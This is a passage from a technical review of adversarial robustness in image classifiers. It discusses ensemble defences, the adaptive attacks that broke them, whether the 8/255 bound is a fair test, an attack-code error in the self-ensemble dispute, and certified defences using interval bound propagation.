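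A second experiment avoids most of that problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied networks and trained them further on 240,000 images of digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, with no noticeable change in how easily attacks fooled each network by itself. Learning from a common teacher had made the networks fail on more of the same images, which a defender would not have noticed by testing each network separately.

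The measure suits a collection of separate systems better than it suits an ensemble. If an ensemble rejects every image on which its members disagree, the attacker needs a single image that fools all of them. For a given original image, a pool that needs two attacks is therefore as safe from that attacker as a pool that needs four, provided the counts are exact. But the counts are estimates, and the true numbers may be lower.

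### Training members to differ

The obvious reply to He and colleagues is that their defences combined parts that nobody had trained to fail differently. Bagnall and colleagues had already tried a penalty on agreement, which also discouraged the networks from agreeing on the right label. In 2019 Pang and others proposed an objective called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which leaves the top label out of the comparison:

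loss = Σ cross-entropy − α · H − β · V²

The first term is the sum of the members' ordinary losses. H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly over the labels. V is the volume spanned by the members' probabilities for the remaining labels, after scaling each member's list to length one. The weights α and β set how much diversity counts.

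With two members, V² is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity of their lists of wrong-class probabilities. Suppose both members correctly give "cat" a probability of 0.80. If one gives "dog" 0.18 and "truck" 0.02, and the other gives "dog" 0.02 and "truck" 0.18, V² is about 0.95. If both give "dog" 0.18 and "truck" 0.02, V² is 0. Training therefore rewards members that agree on "cat" but disagree about the runner-up. The aim is that an attack which pushes one member towards "dog" will not push the other the same way. But the objective depends only on the predictions and does not directly control how they change when an attacker alters the image.

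Error-correcting output codes give the members different tasks instead. Each class receives a codeword, such as a string of 16 zeros and ones, and each of 16 networks learns to predict one digit. One network might learn to answer 1 for cats, ships and frogs, and 0 for the other seven classes. The system joins the answers and chooses the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest places. If any two codewords differ in at least d places, the system can correct this many wrong answers:

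⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With d = 8, the system corrects up to three wrong answers. If the output for a cat picture has three wrong digits, it differs from the codeword for "cat" in three places and from every other codeword in at least five. With four wrong digits, it can be equally close to "cat" and "dog". The code therefore protects against an attacker who can fool at most three networks at once, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer if four fail together.

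### Three published ensembles under stronger attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and found that all of them were less accurate than the original papers had reported. Three were ensembles: one trained with the ADP objective, one that used codes, and EMPIR, which combines the predictions of three networks with different numerical precision by majority vote. The attacker had full knowledge, and all the results below are for CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity bound.

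| Ensemble | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity objective (ADP) | 48.4% at epsilon 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at epsilon 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| Mixed precision (EMPIR) | 13.5% at epsilon 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

The ADP result is especially damaging because the bound was only about a third of the usual 8/255. The new attack on EMPIR left far lower accuracy than the original test did, even though it was allowed less than a third as much change.

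The paper on the code ensemble reported nearly 40% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that bound can turn every picture grey, which limits robust accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed in the code that the original attack had failed because of gradient masking.

Their results show that the members of all three ensembles shared weaknesses that the first evaluations had missed. They did not conclude that diversity has no value, and some version of these methods may improve robustness.

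### Codes with independent networks

The networks in the broken code ensemble were less separate than they sounded. They worked in groups of four, and each group shared most of its early layers. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, rebuilt the design with different amounts of sharing and attacked each version with full knowledge. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, under whichever of their L-infinity attacks worked best:

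| Length of the code | Groups of four share layers | Pairs share layers | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that shared features make members fail together. With a code of 16 digits, removing the shared layers raised accuracy by 25 points. Independence was not enough by itself, however, since an ensemble of 16 independent ordinary networks scored almost 0%. The networks needed both separate features and different tasks. (The ordinary networks also had a different loss and a shorter training schedule, so the codes may not account for the whole difference.)

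A larger ensemble helped a little when the networks shared layers and not at all when they were independent. Longer codes can correct more errors, but Philippon and Gagné found it harder to keep so many tasks distinct. Any two networks had to treat at least three of the ten classes differently in the 16-digit code, but might differ on only one in the 64-digit code. Networks with nearly the same task are more likely to make the same mistakes.

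The correction limit is also less strict than the formula suggests, because the system adds up the networks' confidence instead of counting digits. Suppose the codes for "cat" and "dog" differ in eight digits, and an attack on a cat image makes three of the eight corresponding networks wrong with full confidence. If the other five are right but each has a confidence below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, "dog" wins with only three networks wrong.

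Philippon and Gagné did not use AutoAttack, so 26.4% may be too high. They cite the fall in accuracy to about zero at an epsilon of 0.08 as evidence against serious gradient masking. That rules out the most obvious failure of the earlier evaluation, but it doesn't show that the attacks were as strong as possible at 0.031.

A code ensemble could also act as a detector by rejecting any image whose digits do not match a codeword exactly. An attacker would then have to change at least eight digits instead of four, because a code can detect more errors than it can correct. Tramèr and colleagues raised this idea but left it as an exercise. Philippon and Gagné's results suggest that it would help little when the networks share layers. For such networks, the most common number of wrong digits on an attacked image was exactly the minimum distance between codewords, which is what happens when the digits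 match another class's codeword. With independent networks, attacks fooled fewer members at once, so exact matching might catch more of them. It would also reject many clean images. If each of 16 networks were right on 98% of clean images and their errors were independent, all 16 would be right on only 72%.

Adversarial training in which each network learned from attacks on itself raised the independent 16-digit ensemble's accuracy under attack from 26.4% to 41.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.8% to 80.7%. When the training images came from attacks on the whole ensemble, accuracy under attack was only 34.2%. Philippon and Gagné's explanation is that an attack needs to fool only about four of the 16 networks to fool the ensemble, so many of the others train on images that don't fool them.

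Even the improved ensemble did not beat one well-trained network. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Pang and colleagues' later work had 82.7% clean accuracy and 48.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The networks in the code ensemble were small and had a different design, so the comparison does not show whether codes would help stronger members.

### When averaging two networks helps

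Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved a result in favour of ensembles. It concerns ambiguous pairs, which are images that lie close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial training tends to smooth a classifier's response to small changes, so the classifier may give both images in such a pair the same label.

An invented pair shows how averaging can help. In the table, each entry gives the probabilities of "cat" and "dog":

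| Image | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Dog | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Network A labels both the cat image and the dog image "cat", and network B labels both "dog", so each is right once. The average of their outputs is right both times, because on each image the network that is right is more confident than the one that is wrong. If both networks had labelled both images "cat", the average would also have been right only once.

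Deng and Mu proved this intuition under certain assumptions. Two networks have a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one, whether the system averages their outputs or takes the larger score for each label. The networks must be multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with limits on their weights and on the curvature of their loss. They must also be reasonably good already, with at least a 42.5% probability of labelling one image of the pair correctly with high confidence and giving the other the same label with less confidence.

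The theorem does not give a robust accuracy for any epsilon. It compares average errors on a given set of difficult images, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image an attacker can find near each original. Deng and Mu say that the theorem covers only two networks and that they hope to extend it to more. The theorem also compares two networks with one of the same kind, which leaves open whether one larger network would be a better defence.

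Their method, iGAT, uses this idea to improve existing ensembles. It attacks the whole ensemble, tends to assign each attacked image to the members that handle it best, and adds a penalty for the worst mistakes. With eight small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, it raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 35.5% to 40.4%. For two other methods, CLDL and DVERGE, the gain was 0.3 percentage points or less.

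How the system combined the members' outputs sometimes mattered more. An ensemble trained with GAL, a method designed to make the members' gradients point in different directions, scored 36.8% when it averaged the outputs and 9.3% when it took the largest score for each label. Taking the largest score lets one badly fooled member determine the answer, so adding members can give an attacker more targets.

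### Diversity, adversarial training and size

Adversarial training probably explains why one ADP ensemble had 35.5% accuracy at 8/255, while the one Tramèr and colleagues tested, which relied on the diversity objective alone, had 0% even at the smaller bound of 0.01. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three ResNet-20 networks using both ADP and attacked images, and their ensemble scored 36.1% under AutoAttack at 0.031. Almost all of its robustness therefore seems to come from the attacked images.

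Li and colleagues also provide a more direct way to separate the contributions. Their own method, CEAT, gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. When it trains member a, the weight depends on the probabilities that members b and c give to the correct label:

weight = exp(μ · |p_b − p_c|)

With μ = 5, if b gives an image a probability of 0.9 and c gives it 0.3, the image's weight is about 20. If b and c give the same probability, the weight is 1. The weight multiplies a penalty on the difference between a's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of the image, so a learns to give stable outputs on images where its vote is most likely to decide the result. A similar penalty on clean images protects accuracy on them.

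They added these parts one at a time, using three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and twenty-step PGD at 0.031:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on attacks against the whole ensemble | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| The same, with both penalties equally weighted | 85.3% | 58.4% |
| The same, with weights based on disagreement | 85.7% | 59.3% |

The disagreement weights, the only addition here that needs several members, contributed less than one point. The penalties contributed about two, and a defender could use them on a single network. The plain version in the first row already beat all six older diversity methods, which scored between 42.6% and 51.4%. Their training settings may have lowered some of those scores. Li and colleagues point out that ADP, GAL and TRS used one optimiser for all members, while DVERGE and two others trained each member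 on attacks against that member alone.

This last point conflicts with Philippon and Gagné's finding that attacks on individual members produce better training images. The two kinds of ensemble may need different training. An attack on the whole ensemble has to weaken most of the members when the ensemble averages three networks, but it can leave most of them unaffected when the ensemble uses a 16-digit code.

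Size contributed little either. CEAT with three identical networks scored 51.8% under AutoAttack. Adding a fourth network, or using three different architectures, raised this by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Results for older methods from the two papers point the same way, although the training differed:

| Method | Eight networks, Deng and Mu | Three networks, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 36.1% |
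| GAL | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% |

These figures are all for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at about 8/255. Ensembles of eight networks were not consistently better than ensembles of three. TRS, another method that separates the members' gradients, has a 30-point gap, which shows how much the rest of the training can matter.

CEAT's 51.8% is respectable for three very small networks, but it is far below the 75% of Wu and colleagues' single classifier, which is much larger and was trained on many generated images. Neither paper trained a single network with the same total size, data and computing time as its ensemble, so their results can't show that splitting those resources among several members is worthwhile.

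Some recent work still presents low transfer as evidence of security. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several filters so that their gradients and outputs differ, then makes PGD images against one filter and tests them on another. In the results involving one of the filters, accuracy was between 49% and 76% at an epsilon of 4/255, half the usual bound. *CEAR* (2026) also trains its members to reduce transfer, and one of its experiments attacks a single network at a time and measures success across the ensemble. These tests measure resistance to an attacker who knows only one member, but not to one who attacks all the members together, which is how He and colleagues defeated three detectors despite transfer rates as low as 18%.

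## Whether a fixed bound of 8/255 is the right test

*DRIFT* reports tests at 4/255, so readers can't compare its scores directly with those of ensembles attacked at 8/255. A shared bound avoids this problem, but 8/255 is only a convention. Critics have argued that it rules out harmless changes while allowing conspicuous noise and sometimes changes that alter what a person sees in the picture.

### Arguments for and against one bound

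A simple calculation shows whether an attack stayed within an L-infinity bound, so nobody has to judge how noticeable the change is. The bound rules out attacks that paint over the image, and defenders cannot dismiss a successful attack within it as too obvious.

A shared bound also makes scores comparable. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes the leaderboard of that name, provides software that takes a classifier, a dataset and a type of bound, and returns the classifier's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack. Its designers warn that accuracy under AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. For one model, the AutoAttack figure was lower than the one the original researchers had reported, but still too high.

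The main objection is that the bound is a poor measure of what people notice. Brightening a whole picture by nine steps out of 255 breaks the bound, though few people would see the difference. Moving a picture one pixel left can change a value at the edge of a black object on a white background by all 255 steps, though the picture still shows the same thing. Yet the bound allows coloured noise of eight steps on every value.

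A classifier can do well within the bound and fail on ordinary changes outside it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) cites earlier work in which the leading L-infinity-robust models were vulnerable to shifts and rotations. This matters to a defender whose attackers can hold a picture up to a camera at an angle, though it doesn't refute any claim made for the bound.

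### Attack success and detection at smaller bounds

A score at 8/255 also covers only one attack strength. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack at five strengths, from 8/255 down to 0.5/255, against WideResNet classifiers without adversarial training, and tried to detect the resulting images.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had found that AutoAttack's changes show a systematic pattern among the waves, though no obvious one among the pixels. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to tell clean images from attacked ones by the strengths of their waves. One version of the detector uses only the pixels,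 and another uses the classifier's activations.

Lorenz and colleagues measured how often an attack fools the classifier and also escapes detection:

undetected success = attack success rate × miss rate

At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, this is 56.4% × 26.3%, or about 14.9%. The table gives the results for the pixel version:

| Epsilon | Attacks that change the label | Attacks that the detector misses | Undetected successes | Clean images rejected |
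|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 41.3% | 9.6% | 52.7% |

The paper does not report the last column, which is calculated from the paper's F1 scores by assuming that half of the test images were clean. F1 scores combine missed attacks and false alarms. The miss rate at 0.5/255 is the undetected share divided by the attack success rate.

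As epsilon shrinks, the attack fools the classifier less often, but the detector also misses more of the successful attacks. The attacker does best at 1/255. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can use 1/255, so the 0% in the first row is very weak evidence of security within the larger bound.

The detector also flags many clean images when attacks are weak. At 1/255, it misses a quarter of the attacks even though it rejects 38% of clean images. At 0.5/255, it flags 59% of attacked images and 53% of clean ones, which is little better than guessing. The false positive rate changes from row to row, which suggests that Lorenz and colleagues trained a new detector for each strength. A real defender has to choose one detector without knowing what strength the attacker will use, and would probably do worse.

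Lorenz and colleagues also concluded that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as pictures get larger. Their ImageNet results support this at 8/255 but not at 1/255. These are the shares of undetected successes:

| Picture width | 8/255, pixels | 1/255, pixels | 8/255, activations | 1/255, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.0% | 48.8% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 4.3% | 54.6% | 0% | 5.7% |
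| 128 | 0.7% | 47.3% | 0.3% | 6.7% |

On these larger datasets, even the weakest attacks nearly always changed the label, so an attacker could make smaller changes and still succeed almost as often. The activation version looks much better at 1/255, but its F1 score at a width of 128 implies that it also rejected about 38% of clean images at that bound, up from about 3% at 8/255.

The results at 0.5/255 matter less in practice, because saving a picture as an ordinary image file rounds a change of 0.5/255 to either 0 or 1/255.

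### Why AutoAttack is easy to detect

Lorenz and colleagues took the near-perfect detection at 8/255 as evidence that the benchmark is unrealistically strong. They pointed out that other attacks fool the classifier just as often and are much harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the pixel version missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner images. Neither attack has an L-infinity bound, so some of these images may exceed 8/255.

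Their results are a good reason not to test detectors with AutoAttack alone, but a much weaker argument against the bound. AutoAttack tends to use the whole allowance because a larger change usually raises the classifier's loss, and its objective doesn't reward evading a detector. For a classifier without a detector, a mislabelled image within the bound is a failure however conspicuous it is. To be robust at 8/255, a detector has to handle every image within the bound, including those that differ from the original by only one step and any DeepFool images that fall inside it.

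Lorenz and colleagues did not test the Fourier detector on classifiers with adversarial training. RobustBench mainly ranks such classifiers, and attacks on them may leave different traces from attacks on ordinary networks. They also did not try an attacker who targets the detector itself.

Later tests at smaller bounds mostly fit the main pattern. Lapid and colleagues' RADAR generally missed more attacks at smaller bounds. Zhou and colleagues' USAD still flagged every batch in which all the images had been attacked at 4/255, though it had the advantage of testing ten images at once.

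*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* acknowledges the criticism but still treats a top rank on RobustBench as compelling evidence for a method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, uses FGSM and PGD as its main test, partly because of the criticism and partly because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinary models below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to rank.

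That complaint is fair, but a weaker attack can reward models that mask their gradients. A smaller epsilon would be a better fix. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack failed on 44% of images at 1/255 and on 77% at 0.5/255, so ordinary models can still be compared at these bounds.

### When people no longer see the original object

A more serious objection to 8/255 is that a change of that size may make the original label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why the best CIFAR-10 classifiers had reached only about 71% robust accuracy when clean accuracy was close to 100%. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack, but the curves level off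 near 90% even with unlimited, perfect-quality training images.

Three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the original label no longer fitted the picture. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also get only about 90% of AutoAttack images right.

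CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the network was right on 7,371 of them. Without the 727 invalid images, its robust accuracy would be 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.5%, instead of 73.7%. The bound therefore makes this network look somewhat worse than it is, but most of its errors (1,902 of 2,629) are on valid images.

There were only three raters, all from the research team, and outsiders might draw the line elsewhere. The match between the two 90% figures is also less reliable than it looks, because one is extrapolated far beyond any existing network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

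The share of invalid images probably depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and others in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily. An ordinary network can often be fooled by faint noise that leaves the object recognisable. Invalid images should therefore be rarer in tests of ordinary classifiers, which are what most detectors protect.

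*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the opposite failure, in which people see a different image class but the classifier keeps its original answer. The study altered handwritten MNIST digits to cause this failure, and 40 people judged the results. On the images that had changed for people, the classifiers that were more robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people less often. A fixed-bound test counts the unchanged answer as correct, so it can reward a classifier for ignoring a real change. Researchers often use bounds far above 8/255 for MNIST, so the study does not show how common the problem is at 8/255.

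If an altered image of a horse no longer looks like a horse, a classifier that follows human judgement is marked wrong, but a detector can reject the image and succeed under Tramèr's definition. Invalid images may therefore limit classifiers to about 90% without putting the same limit on detectors.

Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to produce only valid images. This would make the test fairer, but someone would have to judge validity, so the result would no longer depend on a simple calculation. A smaller change would be to keep the bound, show people a sample of the successful attacks and report how many of the images people also mislabel.

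### An ensemble inside one network

Both the calculation and the human judgement mattered in a dispute over the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The defence makes an ensemble out of the parts of a single network.

The defence first shrinks a 32-pixel-wide picture to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarges each copy back to 32. It stacks these with a full-resolution copy, so the network receives 12 values for each pixel position instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

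Shrinking the picture makes fine noise less useful to an attacker. If each value in the 4-pixel copy is the average of 64 original values, random changes of eight steps up or down mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of one step. To change the small copy by the full eight steps, the attacker must shift whole areas of the picture in the same direction, which is more likely to produce something visible.

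The second part takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer. When they attacked the final output at 8/255, only the last few layers' predictions changed much, and most earlier ones still favoured the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected the predictions of nearby layers. This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as other low transfer rates, because an attacker can target all the layers together.

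The third part, CrossMax, combines the predictions. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, so that no predictor can dominate by giving very large scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across predictors. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third highest when the predictors are layers of one network, and chooses the class with the highest result.

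Here is an invented example with three predictors and a picture of a cat. Each entry gives the scores for cat, dog and truck:

| Predictor | Original scores | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C, fooled by the attack | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −8 |
| Combined | 3, 6, 0.7 (mean) | – | 0, −1, −2 (median) |

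An ordinary average gives "dog" because of C's score of 12. CrossMax gives "cat" because the median does not depend on how far C is from the others. The median of the original scores would also give "cat", so the example does not show why the subtractions are necessary.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the two subtractions on a combination of ten ordinary networks, attacked at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in order, 4% with neither or only the first, and 0% with only the second or with both in reverse order.

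This sharp difference may arise because CrossMax makes the ensemble harder to fool, or because it makes the attack work badly. With a median of three predictors, the combined score for a class depends on at most two of them at a time, so the gradient gives the attacker no information about the third. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking very unlikely after a further test of the same steps.

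Their strongest version combined three of these self-ensembles. They tested it at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for systems that make random choices:

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Light adversarial training | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.2% | 51.3% | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 tests of the new defence used only 128 images, so its 78.1% accuracy represents 100 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 84%. The claimed lead was therefore uncertain even if the attack was as strong as possible.

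Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model is robust if successful attacks on it usually make sense to people. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255, an attack on a picture of a pear divided it into two apples, and another made an elephant green and spiky, like a dinosaur. Attacks this large can show which features the model uses, but they do not show that it resists small changes.

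### The error in the first evaluation

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported that an attack designed for this defence reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack code kept each pixel value within 8/255 of where it was at the start of each round, when it should have kept it within 8/255 of the original image. A value of 60 could move to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 84 in the third, and pass the check every time. After 20 rounds it could reach 220, a change of 160/255.

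When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. He shows one attacked image that differs from its original by 83/255, which anyone can see. From the 16th round, the accumulated limit was at least 128/255, enough to turn any picture grey, so the near-zero result was not reliable evidence of accuracy at 8/255.

Fort found the error shortly before NeurIPS in December 2024, where he and Lakshminarayanan had a workshop poster on the defence. Zhang agreed with him on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior researcher on the evaluation, acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later. Tramèr and Carlini, who also worked on the evaluation, had written much of the standard advice on testing defences, so the mistake is easy to miss.

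### What the corrected results support

Zhang and colleagues published a corrected evaluation in February 2025, using ten runs on 100 images from each dataset. The last column below is calculated from the sample size alone:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy before the new attack | Robust accuracy under the corrected attack | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% | 6–19% |
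| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% | 9–22% |

The conclusion that the tested version is not robust therefore still holds, but the claim that its accuracy is almost zero does not. A hundred images is a small sample for ranking defences, though it is large enough to distinguish 11% from 62%. The figures also suggest that meaningful-looking attacks on this network were a poor indicator of its robust accuracy. Both figures are still only upper limits on robust accuracy.

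Fort objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested a demonstration version from a public notebook. He attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network, correctly limiting the attack to 8/255, and it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This result is believable and does not contradict the 14%, since the two models were different. But Fort calls it preliminary and does not say how many images he used. The result also falls well short of confirming the 46.3% that the original paper reported for a single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100.

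Fort also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture showed. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea, as the model had. A change within 8/255 can therefore mislead people as well as a model, at least on small pictures with few answers to choose from, but two selected images aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

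Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 28% of the images that fooled their network were invalid. If the same share applied to the 89 CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble got wrong in the corrected evaluation, roughly 25 of them would be invalid. Counting those as correct would raise robust accuracy from 11% to about 36%, still far below 62%. Altered meanings could explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

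Fort's note came out in January 2025, before the corrected evaluation, so it addresses the near-zero result and not the new figures. Neither side appears to have published a further reply.

### Checking the final image

The practical lesson is to measure the final image against the original in a separate script, as Zhang and colleagues now advise. The script should load the untouched original from the dataset and the finished attack from a saved file, then check every image:

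max over i of |x_final,i − x_original,i| ≤ 8/255

The check on the bound should allow for tiny rounding errors and also confirm that every value lies between 0 and 1. A check inside the attack code is not enough, because it can use the same wrong starting image as the attack. In the first evaluation, every round passed its own check, but a separate script that printed the largest distance in the whole set would have shown that the attack had broken the bound.

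The tester should then run the whole defence on the saved images, because saving rounds pixel values to whole steps and can remove small changes that the attack needed. Rounding can't take a value past the bound, since the original value and the eight-step limit are both whole numbers. A defence that adds random noise also needs several runs, with a clear rule for what counts as a success. If it mislabels an image 30% of the time, ten runs will produce at least one wrong label in 97% of cases, but a majority vote over the runs will usually be right.

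It also helps to look at some of the images. A change of 83/255 is easy to distinguish by eye from one of 8/255, and looking would also show whether the horse is still recognisable.

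## What can be proved for every image within the bound

Even the corrected attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no image within the bound of a particular original defeats the system. The share of test images with a certificate, called certified accuracy, is a lower limit on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack within the bound.

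### A proof for one linear score

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a linear score, w·x + b. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the attacker does the most damage by moving every value by epsilon in the direction that lowers the score:

lowest score = w·x + b − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −2) and bias b = 0 gives the image x = (0.5, 0.2) a score of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The absolute weights add up to 5, so an attack can lower the score by at most 5 times epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.1, the score stays at or above 0.6, so no attack can change the label. With an epsilon of 0.25, an attack can reach the image (0.25, 0.45), which scores −0.15. The proof works for any epsilon below 0.22, and for a linear score, an attack exists whenever the proof fails.

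### Passing intervals through a network

A network calculates many linear scores in layers, usually with a ReLU after each layer except the last, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends a range of possible values through these layers instead of a single image. At each layer it takes the centre c and half-width r of every incoming range and computes:

new centre = W·c + b

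new half-width = |W|·r

W holds the layer's weights, and |W| holds the same weights without their minus signs. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. If the true class's lowest possible score at the last layer is above every other class's highest, every image within the bound gets the correct label. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* that computing the ranges takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

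The ranges always contain the true values, but they are usually too wide. Suppose a first layer computes h₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, and the final score is h₁ − h₂. For the same image and an epsilon of 0.1, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.6, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.1. IBP therefore gives a lowest final score of 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5. But h₁ is 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 1.1 only when x₁ is 0.6, so no single image produces both. The final score simplifies to x₁ − x₂, which never falls below 0.1, so the label is safe, but IBP can't prove this because its lower bound is negative.

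Each additional layer repeats this error on ranges that are already too wide. Baharlouei and colleagues ran IBP on 400 points, using a two-layer network and an equivalent network with one more layer. IBP failed to verify 13 points on the first network and 21 on the second.

Defenders can include the interval bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tighter. They can also use a more precise verifier after training. One such verifier, β-CROWN, treats negative and positive inputs as separate cases for each ReLU whose input range includes both. With N such ReLUs there may be 2 to the power N cases, which makes β-CROWN too slow to use during large-scale training.

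### Adding a reject class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, extended IBP to a classifier with one extra output, "reject". For an image x with the correct label y, the defender has to prove this for every wrong class k:

min over x′ within ε of x of max( z_y(x′) − z_k(x′) , z_⊥(x′) − z_k(x′) ) ≥ 0

Here z is the score of a class and ⊥ is the reject class. For every image within the bound, the true class or the reject class must score at least as high as every wrong class.

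The true class may outscore a wrong class on some images within the bound, and the reject class may outscore it on the rest. For example, suppose an attack moves an image along a path from t = 0 to t = 1, where the true class leads the wrong class by 1 − 2t and the reject class leads it by 2t − 0.5. Neither lead stays positive along the whole path, but their average is always 0.25, so at least one of them is positive at every point. Baharlouei and colleagues base their proof on this idea, looking for a weighted average of the leads that never falls below zero. Such an average is a linear function of the values entering the last layer, so the interval method applies to it.

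In line with his theorem, Tramèr compared the detector's certified CIFAR-10 results with those of a certified classifier from 2020 at half the bound:

| Bound for detection | Certified accuracy with detection | Bound for classification | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

(The detector's published error of 63.63% at 8/255 gives 36.4%, slightly less than the 37% in Tramèr's table.)

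Tramèr took the close match as further support for the factor of two. He also noted that the comparison means less for certified defences. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the bound, so a slow classifier with a high certified accuracy would not be surprising.

### A certificate used as a detector

A certified classifier can also act as a detector without the huge search in Tramèr's general construction. It tries to certify each input at 4/255 and rejects the input if the proof fails. If a clean image is certified, then by Tramèr's halfway-point argument no image within 8/255 of it can be certified for a different label.

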